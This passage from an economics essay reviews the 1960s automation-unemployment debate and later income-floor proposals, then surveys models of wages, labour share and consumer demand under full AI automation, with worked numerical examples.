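The survey is good evidence that computers were not causing mass dismissals, but its scope was limited, as Bell partly acknowledged. Federal agencies were growing, so they had other work for displaced clerks, whom a shrinking employer might have dismissed. The survey also counted only people who already had jobs, so it missed clerks whom agencies would have hired if they had not installed computers. Bell accepted that automated industries would add fewer jobs than before, and saw this as the way living standards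 rise.

Leon Keyserling, who had been President Truman's chief economic adviser, wrote to The New York Review of Books that November to support Bell on unemployment. But he thought the faster productivity growth of the last few years was a better guide than Bell's long-run averages. That growth would probably continue or speed up, he argued, and the economy would then need to grow faster to keep people in work. Bell replied that evidence collected for the new presidential commission, of which he was a member, suggested that no technology still unknown in 1965 was likely to be important before 1985.

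### Weak demand or the wrong workers

The committee held that machines were becoming more capable faster than many people could keep up, which economists would call a claim about structural unemployment. Bell relied on a test of this claim from *The nature and sources of unemployment in the United States* (Solow, 1964). Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reasoned that if technology was shutting out certain kinds of workers, unemployment should have become more uneven, with unskilled workers and declining regions accounting for a growing share.

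According to Bell, Solow found no increase in the differences between regions from 1950 to 1960, and little change in how unemployment was divided between occupations and industries. Unemployment had risen in much the same way for everyone, as happens when customers spend too little.

Solow and Bell both served on the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, the presidential commission that published *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). Its members also included Walter Reuther, head of the car workers' union, and Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

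The commission accepted that technology was advancing faster than before the war. In a sample of 20 major innovations, the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years at the start of the century to 14 years after 1945. But the commission found no sharp break in the pace of change and did not expect one within ten years. Outside farming, growth in output per hour had risen only from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year.

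The commission summed up its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". A new machine may determine which people lose their jobs, but total spending determines how many people are out of work and for how long. The commission compared the labour market to a queue, with the workers employers prefer at the front. Employers hire from the front until they have enough people. Less educated workers are more often unemployed because they are near the back, and when spending rises, employers hire from further down the queue.

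The commission also set out the arithmetic of unemployment. To keep the rate steady, output has to grow at roughly this speed:

required growth = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − yearly fall in hours per worker

For the years after 1965, the commission expected output per hour to grow by 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent, while hours fell by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. Output would therefore have to grow by about 4.3 per cent a year to stop unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 points would have prevented the rise in unemployment over that period, a shortfall that tax cuts or public spending could easily have closed.

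The formula is sound, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Theobald and Boggs. It treats growth in output per hour as something separate from growth in output. If machines did all the extra work, output per hour would rise as fast as output, and no amount of growth would bring unemployment down. The commission could reasonably ignore that possibility in 1966, because Congress had asked it to look only ten years ahead. (Leontief complained about this when he brought up the horses.)

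### What happened to unemployment

Congress passed a large tax cut early in 1964, when unemployment was 5.4 per cent. Employment rose by about 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965, and unemployment was about 4 per cent by the time the commission finished its report. Computers kept spreading throughout this period. If they had been the main cause of unemployment, a tax cut should not have reduced it much.

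The committee had also expected little improvement in Black unemployment, but the commission reported that young, unskilled and Black workers gained more than proportionately as employment grew. In 1965 the unemployment rate of people with no more than eight years of schooling fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent, while that of college graduates fell only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent. This fits the idea of a hiring queue better than the idea that machines had made unskilled workers unemployable.

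The tax cut was not the only change, however. Killingsworth (1979), in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, argued that economists had given it far too much credit. Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist, had been on the losing side of the debate in the 1960s. He looked at the whole fall from 5.4 per cent in early 1964 to a low of 3.3 per cent in 1969, a drop of 2.1 percentage points, and attributed most of it to other causes:

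| Cause | Effect on the unemployment rate by 1969 |
|---|---|
| Young men drafted for Vietnam or enrolling in college because of the war | −0.9 points |
| Growth of government job and training schemes, and a 1965 decision to count people on them as employed | −0.5 points |
| Changes to the definition of unemployment in 1967 | −0.2 points |
| Total | −1.6 points |

On these figures, unemployment would have stayed at about 4.9 per cent without the war, the schemes and the new definitions. Killingsworth added that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries, and that fewer men with little education had jobs in 1969 than in 1965. This fall in employment and the commission's finding can both be true, because unemployment also falls when people stop looking for work. Killingsworth also distrusted unemployment rates by occupation, which weakens one part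 of Solow's test.

His case is a serious argument against treating the 1960s as a clean experiment in tax cuts, but it supports the committee's forecast less. Weapons orders also add to demand, and when they came, employers found workers to fill them. Bell had expected this in 1965, when he quoted an economist who doubted that anyone would still be unemployed if the United States got into another war like Korea. Killingsworth also defined structural unemployment broadly, to include the effects of industries moving away and consumers changing their tastes. Even if he was right that there was more of it than Solow thought, machines caused only part of it.

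### Where the forecast failed

The committee was wrong about timing. It expected "no significant job creation" in the private sector in the coming years if computers spread to services. Theobald went further, writing that many people born in the 1950s and 1960s had no prospect of ever holding an ordinary job. He quoted estimates that conventional work would in future need only 10 per cent, or even 2 per cent, of the labour force. People born in those decades are now at or near retirement, and most have spent their adult lives in work.

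The promised abundance did not arrive either. Bell estimated in 1965 that running every factory at full capacity would add no more than 7 or 8 per cent to national output. Theobald himself put unused potential at $60 billion a year, roughly a tenth of output at the time. That could have relieved a great deal of poverty, but it was far from unlimited production.

The diagnosis was mostly wrong as well. The committee saw idle factories alongside idle workers and took this as a sign that machines had broken the old way of distributing income. But firms that are replacing people with better machines would normally keep the machines busy. When both are idle, it is more likely that firms have too few customers, and the recovery after 1964 supports this explanation. Killingsworth's figures are still consistent with some lasting mismatch between workers and jobs, especially among men with little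 schooling.

None of this tests the conditional argument, because the machines of 1964 were far from general-purpose. Seligman counted about 20,000 computers in the United States in 1963, mostly used for calculations and paperwork. A counterexample would be an economy with cheap general-purpose machines where most people still earned good pay for their work.

The failure does matter for anyone who claims that the condition is now being met. The committee included able people working from real figures, and they mistook an ordinary shortage of spending and a few years of good productivity growth for the end of employment. The same mistake is possible today. Conversable Economist reports that when its author brings up the 1960s, people usually reply that today's technology is completely different. The author is wary of that reply because such claims have often seemed plausible at the time and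 weaker a few years later.

That is a good reason to ask for strong evidence, but one episode cannot show that every later warning is false. Calling the committee early rather than wrong is also too easy, because anyone can say that about a forecast with no deadline, and because the committee told the president that the change was already under way.

### The remedy outlives the forecast

The commission rejected the memorandum's idea that machines were making workers redundant but, like the memorandum, recommended a floor under family incomes. It asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which it thought might cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on the design. One reason was that welfare offices usually cut a family's payment by a dollar for every dollar the family earned, which left little reason to take a job.

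The commission justified the income floor by pointing to poverty. About 35 million Americans were poor, and fewer than a quarter of them received any public assistance. The commission wrote that its concern was "for economic progress, not fear of technological change". It put jobs first because it thought nearly everyone should earn a living and wanted to. The government would be the employer of last resort, starting with about 500,000 public service jobs at a cost of $2 billion. The floor was for people whom work could not support, whereas the committee had wanted to separate income from work.

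Civil rights leaders made a similar choice, putting full employment first in a ten-year plan to end poverty. The A. Philip Randolph Institute (1966), named after its president, a Black trade union leader, published the plan in October 1966 as *A "Freedom Budget" for All Americans*. According to HuffPost's *Martin Luther King and a Freedom Budget for All Americans*, Rustin and Keyserling wrote it. Rustin had endorsed the Triple Revolution memorandum in 1964, and Keyserling had sided with Bell against it.

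According to *The Freedom Budget at 45*, the plan promised a job to everyone ready and willing to work, and a guaranteed income only to people who could not or should not work. Martin Luther King wrote the foreword, which called for "full and fair employment for all". He also spoke in support of the plan on the day of its launch, according to the archive record of his *Statement on the introduction of the Freedom Budget* (1966). Congress never enacted the plan.

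King moved closer to the committee's remedy the next year, when he endorsed a guaranteed income in his book *Where Do We Go from Here*. In a sermon in Washington on 31 March 1968, four days before his murder, he spoke of a triple revolution in technology, weapons and human rights. He still counted automation and cybernation among the great changes of the age, despite two years of falling unemployment and the commission's report.

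The next important proposal came from a Republican president, Richard Nixon. His *Address to the Nation on Domestic Programs* (1969) called for completely replacing the welfare system. His Family Assistance Plan, which his adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan helped to design, would have provided an income floor for families of the unemployed and the working poor. To qualify, parents would have had to find work or enrol in job training (Nixon Foundation, 2014).

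Nixon distinguished his plan from the guaranteed income the committee had asked for. A guaranteed income, he said in a passage reproduced by Virginia Tech, "establishes a right without any responsibilities". He saw no reason to tax one person so that another could choose to be idle. The committee had assumed that people would be idle because there were no jobs for them, not by choice. Unemployment was below 4 per cent in 1969, so few voters had reason to expect such a shortage of jobs.

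The following year, Nixon (1970) warned Congress in *Statement Announcing Extensions of Welfare Reform Proposals* that it had a "rapidly vanishing opportunity" to pass the plan. Congress did not adopt it. By then the federal government was paying a negative income tax to several hundred families in New Jersey to find out whether people with a guaranteed income would stop working.

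## What economic models say about wages under full automation

The 1964 committee and its critics argued about an economy in which machines could do only a few kinds of work. There are no data on an economy in which machines can do nearly all work, so economists study that case with models. The models can show which assumptions determine whether wages rise or fall, but not whether machines will become that capable.

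### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Much of this research uses a task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses such a model to trace how automation changes the demand for workers.

When a machine takes over a task, the workers it replaces have to compete for the remaining tasks, which holds down pay. Economists call this the displacement effect. The machine also makes the product cheaper, and the extra spending this allows creates demand for people in tasks that machines cannot do. This productivity effect pushes pay up.

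The balance depends largely on how much the machine saves. Suppose a person does a task for $20 an hour. A machine that does it for $19 an hour displaces as many workers as one that does it for $4, but it leaves customers with $1 to spend on other things instead of $16. Acemoglu and Restrepo call it "so-so" automation when machines replace many people but save little.

New tasks also create demand for workers if people have a comparative advantage in them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect and find that it always raises both the demand for labour and the labour share. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares scenarios that differ only in how much new work is assumed to go to people. The labour share settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear and at about 60 per cent if new tasks fully offset automation.

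### When machines can do the new tasks

Reinstatement stops if machines can do each new task more cheaply than people from the day it appears. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide jobs into very small steps, such as recalling a fact or recognising a facial expression, and argue that new occupations are new combinations of old steps. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, involves deciding what one wants, typing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before language models existed. On this view, a machine that could do every basic step could also do any new job that combines them.

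Under full automation, machines would keep displacing workers, and no new tasks would bring those workers back. Lower prices would leave customers with more to spend, but machines would also make whatever they bought with it, so this productivity effect would do little for wages. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) finds the same reversal within a single complex task, where automating some steps raises demand for people in the remaining steps but automating all of them lowers demand for human labor.

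### How easily machines can replace people

Many of the results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers replace people with machines, or the reverse, when their relative cost changes. If pay rises 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines and employers respond by using 5 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5.

When the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is low, each is of little use without the other. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give the example of hammers. When there are too few hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain it. If the elasticity is below 1, adding machines raises labour's share of income, because the income from each machine falls faster than the number of machines grows. Above 1, adding machines lowers labour's share, though wages may still rise. If the elasticity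 is infinite, a machine-hour always replaces the same number of human hours, so adding machines does not make human labour scarcer.

A falling labour share and a falling wage can have quite different thresholds. In the model that Yango (2026) presents in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, better AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity between workers and AI passes 1, but it lowers the wage only above about 3. Yango considers that far higher than the usual estimates. Most studies put the elasticity between labour and capital in general well below 1, according to Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*

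Those estimates are less reassuring than they seem because they combine two kinds of substitution. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) distinguishes substitution between tasks from substitution within a task. A restaurant needs both cooking and serving, so the elasticity of substitution between them is low. But a robot that can cook may be a perfect substitute for the cook. Estimates for the whole economy also depend on how many tasks machines could do at the time. They would be low in any period when machines could do only some of the work, and they could rise a great deal later.

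### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh build a model around this distinction. They rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of compute, or hardware capacity, a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when machines can do every task that people can. Tasks complement each other, but within any task that machines can do, a unit of capital does exactly what a worker does.

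A small version of their model has one worker and *K* machines. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and let the elasticity between tasks be 0.5. Output *Y* and the wage *w* are then

*Y* = 1 / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²) and *w* = (1 − Φ)² × *Y*²

as long as Φ is no greater than *K*/(1 + *K*). With nine machines, that limit is 90 per cent:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
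|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.96 | 98% |
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.00 | 80% |
| 75% | 8.0 | 4.00 | 50% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.24 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10% |

At first, the machines let the worker concentrate on fewer tasks, and the wage rises from 1 to a peak of about 4.3 when machines can do 68 per cent of tasks. After that, so little work requires a person that the worker stops being scarce, and the wage falls. At 90 per cent, nine machines do nine tenths of the tasks and one worker does the rest, so each contributes the same amount and the wage is back to 1, the same as if machines could do nothing. If machines can do more tasks than that, the worker is equivalent to a tenth machine and the wage stays at 1.

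The wage falls quickly, and before full automation. As the automated share of tasks rises from 80 to 90 per cent, output rises by a ninth and the wage drops by 69 per cent. Korinek and Suh report a similar fall in their own example, where pay grows until machines can do a little over 80 per cent of tasks and then drops by about 85 per cent.

More machines can postpone the fall in wages. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, the wage is about 30 with 99 machines, compared with 1 with nine, because the work that only a person can do limits how much so many machines can produce. Wages therefore depend on whether investment in machines makes people scarcer faster than automation makes them less scarce. But once machines can do every task, the wage in this example is 1 however many machines there are.

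#### Whether human tasks have an upper limit

Korinek and Suh's results depend heavily on whether there is a most complex task that people can do. There may be such a limit because the human brain has finite computing power, which machines could eventually match. If they do, wages collapse, whatever people do with their savings. If there are instead always more complex tasks, some will always remain for people. Laws and customs could have the same effect by reserving certain jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

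Even if some tasks always remain to be automated, under Korinek and Suh's assumptions wages grow in the long run only if machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow fastest when that rate is 9 per cent. These rates are high because the model assumes that once machines can do nearly everything, capital produces half its own value every year, which lets investors add machines very quickly. If capital produced only a fifth of its value a year, the upper limit under the same formula would be 3 per cent.

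They simulate four cases, starting with an economy in which machines do 61 per cent of tasks and workers receive 66 per cent of income:

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
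| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks within a few years, but a long tail remains | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

The figures of 5 and 20 years come from a range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, so the simulations are not independent evidence about timing. The last scenario is the hardest to interpret as it happens, because for several years it looks much like the aggressive AGI case, before investment catches up and wages recover. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, also stresses that wages may decline even if full automation never arrives.

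#### Land, research and protected jobs

Resources that nobody can produce more of, such as land and minerals, make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that these resources earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labor is no longer scarce after 25 years. This happens because investors stop adding machines when there is too little land or material to use with them.

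In the basic model, a worker's pay after the collapse equals what a machine earns, and better technology raises what both can produce. If machines also speed up research, wages can therefore start growing again, although labour's share of income keeps shrinking. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to operate but do not combine them in one model, so their results do not show which would prevail.

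In the model's baseline AGI case, a government that slowed automation to keep wages growing would start to hold machines back in about year 14. Wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually give up almost all the output it could have produced.

### Restrepo's economy of people and compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines where such an economy would end up under two premises. The first is that developers achieve AGI, which Restrepo defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. (For physical work, compute includes the energy that machinery needs.) The second is that the supply of compute grows without limit. AGI in this sense makes it possible to do all valuable work without people, but not necessarily worthwhile.

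He classifies work by whether growth depends on it. Output cannot grow forever unless bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and defending the country, also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Supplementary work can stay at its present level, at a bounded price, while the rest of the economy grows. He suggests that this may include hospitality, crafts, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

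In the paper's model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. Suppose AI did half of it and people did the other half. As compute grew, AI's half would expand but the human half could not. The human half would therefore limit total output and become more and more valuable, until it was worth using compute there too. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because a producer with enough resources may do best by making some of everything. In slides for a talk on the paper, Restrepo asks what use a world with plenty of bread and no wine would be.

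#### What a worker is worth

From then on, a worker contributes to output by saving the compute that would otherwise do the job. If all work is bottleneck work, the contributions of people and compute simply add up:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the compute needed to replace all workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Each worker earns *A* times the compute needed to replace that worker, and labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*).

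Suppose that human work always produces 1 unit of output and each unit of compute also produces 1:

| Human work | Compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Output grows fifty-fold, while workers can buy exactly what they could before. The labour share approaches zero because the rest of output has grown. The paper's title refers to how little people would then add to output. If half of them stopped working, output would fall by a quarter in the first row and by 0.5 per cent in the last.

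Workers' wages fall when AI's efficiency improves more at their own jobs than at other tasks. A uniform improvement would not lower wages, because if every task took a hundredth of the compute, each unit of compute would produce a hundred times as much, and the two changes would cancel out in the formula for pay.

The situation in the last row may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, which could ultimately rise to 10⁵⁴. On those figures, the world's eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of its computers. But AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job. In the extreme case of arithmetic, Korinek and Suh note that a computer needs one operation to do a sum, while a brain needs the equivalent of perhaps billions.

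Supplementary work could give people steady jobs without rising pay. If a restaurant's wages exceeded the cost of the compute that could run it, the owner would switch to compute. People keep these jobs because the large supply of workers holds their pay below that cost. In *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, an article about the paper, Lichtenberg (2026) described such jobs as not important enough to be worth replacing.

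#### Why Restrepo thinks workers as a group would not lose

Restrepo also offers a proof that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. In the proof, a small but representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to and earn their old wages. The rest of the economy loses what they were producing with AI around, which in a competitive market equals their new wages. If the old wages were higher than the new ones, the move would increase total output. But Restrepo assumes that the economy already produces as much as it can, so no move can increase output. The new wages must therefore be at least as high as the old.

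When Restrepo adds AI that does scientific research to his model, output grows even faster. His formula implies that wages rise too, because better technology multiplies what both people and compute can produce. If research doubled the output of everything in the last row of the table, workers would earn 2 instead of 1 but still receive 1 per cent of the total.

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that theory alone does not settle whether full automation would lower wages. He defines full automation as machines being able to make everything people like to consume, using inputs such as electricity that currently cost less than the human labour they replace. But if everybody wanted to run machines, electricity could become much more expensive, and so could machine work, whose cost sets the ceiling on wages.

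#### Smooth and jagged transitions

The path to this end state depends on what limits automation. If AI could already do the work but compute were scarce, firms would automate gradually as compute became available. Total wages would rise throughout, although each group of workers would have periods of falling pay. If compute were plentiful and software were the obstacle, firms would automate each task as soon as a program could do it. Pay could drop suddenly, and it would always drop when AI took over the last task that a group of workers could do.

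Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the second case, in which people whose tasks AI cannot yet do earn temporary premiums. He points to electricians and other workers building data centres, who earn about 32 per cent more than those on other construction projects. The example fits his claim only loosely, because a building boom would raise electricians' pay even if AI had displaced nobody.

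### Objections to Restrepo's model

The sharpest objection to Restrepo's proof about wages is that its economy before AGI has no automation at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of the paper, point out that workers today already benefit from partial automation, and that it is unclear whether full automation would make them better off. In the example with nine machines, a worker who starts with no machines earns 1 both before and after full automation, but the wage falls from 4 to 1 if machines can already do 60 per cent of tasks at the start.

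Different baselines largely explain the apparent conflict between the two models. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse from a level that earlier machines made possible, while in Restrepo's they are only guaranteed not to fall below their level before those machines. For people living now, the drop from today's wages matters more than staying above that earlier level.

The proof also requires people and compute to be the only scarce resources. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals as a possible limit on growth regardless of AI. Restrepo concedes that his zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy, and that the proof then fails for wages alone. He argues that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that wages plus income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would protect landowners, but a tenant whose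 rent rose while their wage stayed the same would be poorer.

Some work may have no machine equivalent. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They add that this hardly affects the main result, because output could grow without limit once AI did enough kinds of work, even if it could not do all of them. Restrepo replies in his slides that human performers would compete with AI entertainment, and that even an art form everyone treasured would provide rising pay for only a few.

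The model also assumes that people divide their spending in the same proportions at every income. But Thompson and colleagues note that people shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. They may also come to want work for its own sake, which full automation would make harder to find. If customers insisted on human workers in the growing categories, wages could be higher than Restrepo expects.

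Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing so fast. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, although specialised AI chips have improved faster. They cite a computer vision study which found that hiring people would remain cheaper for decades for many tasks machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

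Another of their arguments is now out of date. They wrote that AI might need vastly more compute to match people on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, because the best system scored 16 per cent while people averaged 62 per cent. Later systems have scored far higher. The point about cost still holds, since a machine that can do a job may be too expensive to use.

### The case that more automation would raise wages

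Autor and Kausik (2026) are more optimistic about the near future in *Resolving the automation paradox*. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output. Automation lowers that share but usually raises output per worker, so the average wage rises if the gain in output per worker outweighs the fall in the share. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker.

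In the small version of Korinek and Suh's model, automating more can raise wages even as it reduces the labour share, the fraction of output that goes to workers. This happens when the labour share is above the level at which wages are highest. That level is about 66 per cent with nine machines per worker and 55 per cent with 99.

Autor and Kausik estimate that the United States and the eleven other rich countries they studied were above that point. Using US data from 1954 to 2019, they find that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share, say from 60 to 59.4 per cent of income, would raise the average wage by about 2.4 per cent. They attribute about 16 per cent of US real wage growth over the period to the falling share. In the other countries, with data from 1995 to 2021 at the latest, the share rose slightly, and they estimate that the rise reduced wage growth by about 6 per cent.

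These estimates deserve some caution, partly because the eleven other countries share a single estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital, 0.72, with a wide margin of error. The wage effect also depends on the units in which the economists measure capital, because the formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked. If they counted the same American capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars and left their other estimates unchanged, the effect would change sign. Choosing a unit amounts to assuming how much capital a worker needs before more automation raises output. The theorem does not depend on the unit, but it cannot show on its own which side of the peak a country is on.

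Even if the estimates are right, they describe small changes from the economies of 2019 to 2021. The calculation uses an approximation that works when the elasticity of substitution is near 1. Autor and Kausik put the American figure at 0.92, but under full substitution the elasticity would be infinite. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee that wages keep rising as the labour share falls. If the amount of capital is fixed and the labour share falls to zero, wages fall to zero too. In Restrepo's model, wages avoid this only because compute keeps growing, so that workers can earn as much from 1 per cent of an output of 100 as from 50 per cent of an output of 2.

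Autor and Kausik's view is therefore compatible with Korinek and Suh's. They place today's economies on the rising part of a curve that Korinek and Suh expect to turn down. If this is right, pay could keep improving for some time under automation, but that would be poor evidence about what happens after the peak. Autor and Kausik also assume that technology or investment lowers the labour share. They expect wages to fall directly if powerful companies are instead lowering it by charging more or paying less.

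### Rising averages and losing workers

A model with one typical worker can show wages rising even when most people's pay falls, because it shows only the average. Suppose ten workers earn 10 each, and a new system does the work of nine of them more cheaply but makes the tenth much more productive. If pay falls to 8 for the nine and rises to 40 for the tenth, the average rises from 10 to 11.2.

Korinek and Suh examine a version in which workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Once machines can do everything a worker can, that worker earns only what it would cost to use a machine instead. Those who have invested most in their skills lose the most when this happens. People with rarer abilities earn more than before, but their number shrinks as machines improve. In the long run, an ever smaller group may earn ever higher pay while everyone else's wages collapse.

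A worker's wage also depends on which parts of the job are automated. Research by Autor and Thompson, cited by Thompson and colleagues, found that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo's guarantee applies to total wages, so it does not protect these workers unless the workers who gain compensate them.

### Time, ownership and politics

In these models wages adjust until everyone has work, so people lose pay but never become unemployed. Displaced workers also move to their next task without delay or expense. In reality, retraining can take years, some people never find comparable work, and very low-paid jobs may not exist, as in the earlier kitchen example. Korinek and Suh list adjustment costs among the things they would like to add.

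The models allow for one kind of delay, in which AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks but there is at first too little compute to do them. Wages would fall as compute accumulated and replaced people, then rise again once firms had enough of it and the remaining human tasks became scarce. Owners of compute would earn unusually high returns during the shortage.

Korinek and Suh's main model has one representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so differences in ownership barely figure in it. When wages collapse, this household becomes richer because its income from capital rises by more than its wages fall. A household without shares or land would lose its wages without gaining any capital income. Restrepo acknowledges that most income would go to the owners of compute and suggests either paying everyone an income from these gains or treating compute as a public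 resource.

Politics could change the outcome in either direction. In Restrepo's model, workers are paid what they contribute, but Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies might gain enough power to stop paying them that much. Autor and Kausik compare such an economy to countries rich in minerals, which typically have low labour shares, high inequality and poor records on democracy. They cite Norway, which puts its oil profits into a public fund, as a counterexample.

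The models also leave out the possibility that firms cannot sell what they make. In these models, output keeps growing after wages collapse because machine owners spend or invest all the income that workers no longer receive.

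## Whether firms would run out of customers

Some writers argue that automation will be self-defeating because workers are also customers. If machines take over most paid work, they say, too few people will have money to buy what firms produce.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution made this argument in 1964. It called people living on small benefits "crippled consumers". Because these people could not buy goods they needed, it argued, firms did not make those goods, and the workers who would have made them lost their jobs and spent less themselves.

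### Ford's tunnel

The best-known modern version comes from Martin Ford, who ran a software company. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), he pictures the world's consumers as lights floating through a dark tunnel, with each light's brightness representing that consumer's purchasing power. Firms are panels on the walls. When a consumer buys something, their light touches a firm's panel and dims a little, and the lights of that firm's employees brighten.

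Ford then supposes that machines take over perhaps 40 or 50 per cent of ordinary people's jobs and that these people find no other work. The first firms to automate do well because their costs fall while their sales hold up. Once nearly all firms have automated, lost sales outweigh the savings. Firms cannot return their machines for a refund, so they cut more staff, which removes more customers. Eventually the owners' purchasing power falls too.

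Ford argues that a few rich buyers cannot replace many ordinary ones. He imagines selling as many $50 phones as possible in an hour, either to Bill Gates and Warren Buffett or to a thousand average people. The thousand would clearly buy more phones. But total spending also depends on how much each buyer spends, and a billionaire who needs only one phone may also buy a yacht. Whether firms would run out of customers therefore depends on what owners do with the money they no longer pay in wages.

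### A shift from wages to profits

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to owners as profits. Workers spend 90 per cent of their income on consumption and owners spend 40 per cent, so consumption is 54 + 16 = 70. Investment, government purchases and net exports account for the other 30.

If automation moves 20 from wages to profits, workers spend 36 and owners 24, so consumption falls from 70 to 60. The gap is 20 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 10, because workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 40%. Higher investment, exports or government purchases could fill it, as could extra spending by owners or transfers to people who will spend the money.

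If nothing fills the gap, firms cut production, which lowers incomes and therefore spending again. With other spending fixed at 30 and income still split 40 to 60, output falls until it reaches 75:

| | Start | Gap filled | Gap not filled | Other spending falls too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Profits | 40 | 60 | 45 | 36 |
| Consumption | 70 | 60 | 45 | 36 |
| Other spending | 30 | 40 | 30 | 24 |
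| Output | 100 | 100 | 75 | 60 |

When other spending doesn't rise to replace what workers no longer spend, workers lose half their income, but profits are still higher than at the start. A shortage of customers therefore doesn't necessarily hurt owners as a group. They lose only if other spending falls below about 26.7, which could happen if firms respond to poor sales by investing less.

The example leaves out prices. Automation makes some goods cheaper, so a given wage buys more of them. Ford (2009), in *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong*, doubts that lower prices would help enough. He writes that even if shopping at Wal-Mart were free, many low-paid workers would struggle to pay for housing and health care.

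Cheaper goods can also increase the demand for workers. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing economy with a formal sector, which adopts AI, and an informal one. When consumers switch readily to the formal sector's goods, a fall in the price of AI raises sales enough to push wages up, and both sectors expand. This happens only if firms need more workers when they sell more, and general-purpose machines might remove that need.

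### Why each firm would automate anyway

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might keep laying off workers even if they could see their customers disappearing.

Suppose ten identical firms share a market. Replacing one worker saves a firm $40 a day, but the worker's lost pay reduces spending in that market by $60. The ten firms share that loss equally, so the firm that replaced the worker loses $6 in sales and gains $34 overall. If every firm does the same, each saves $40 but loses $60, so they would all be better off if none had automated. Yet each firm gains by replacing a worker, whatever the others do.

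In general, let *s* be the saving from automating a task, ℓ the spending this destroys, and *N* the number of firms. A firm acting alone gains from automating when *s* > ℓ/*N*, while the firms as a group gain only when *s* > ℓ. The lost spending is

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

where *w* is the wage, η is the fraction of lost pay that workers recover through new jobs or benefits, and λ is the fraction of their income they spend in this market. A monopolist bears the whole loss and takes it into account. The more competitors there are, the less of the loss each one bears.

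If each further task is harder to automate than the one before, firms automate fewer tasks, but still more than would maximise their combined profits. In one illustration, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers recover 30 per cent of lost pay, and they spend half their income in the market. With very many competing firms, the automated share of tasks is twice the profit-maximising level. A basic income financed from general revenue would raise every firm's sales without changing its incentive to automate, whereas a tax on each automated task would change that incentive.

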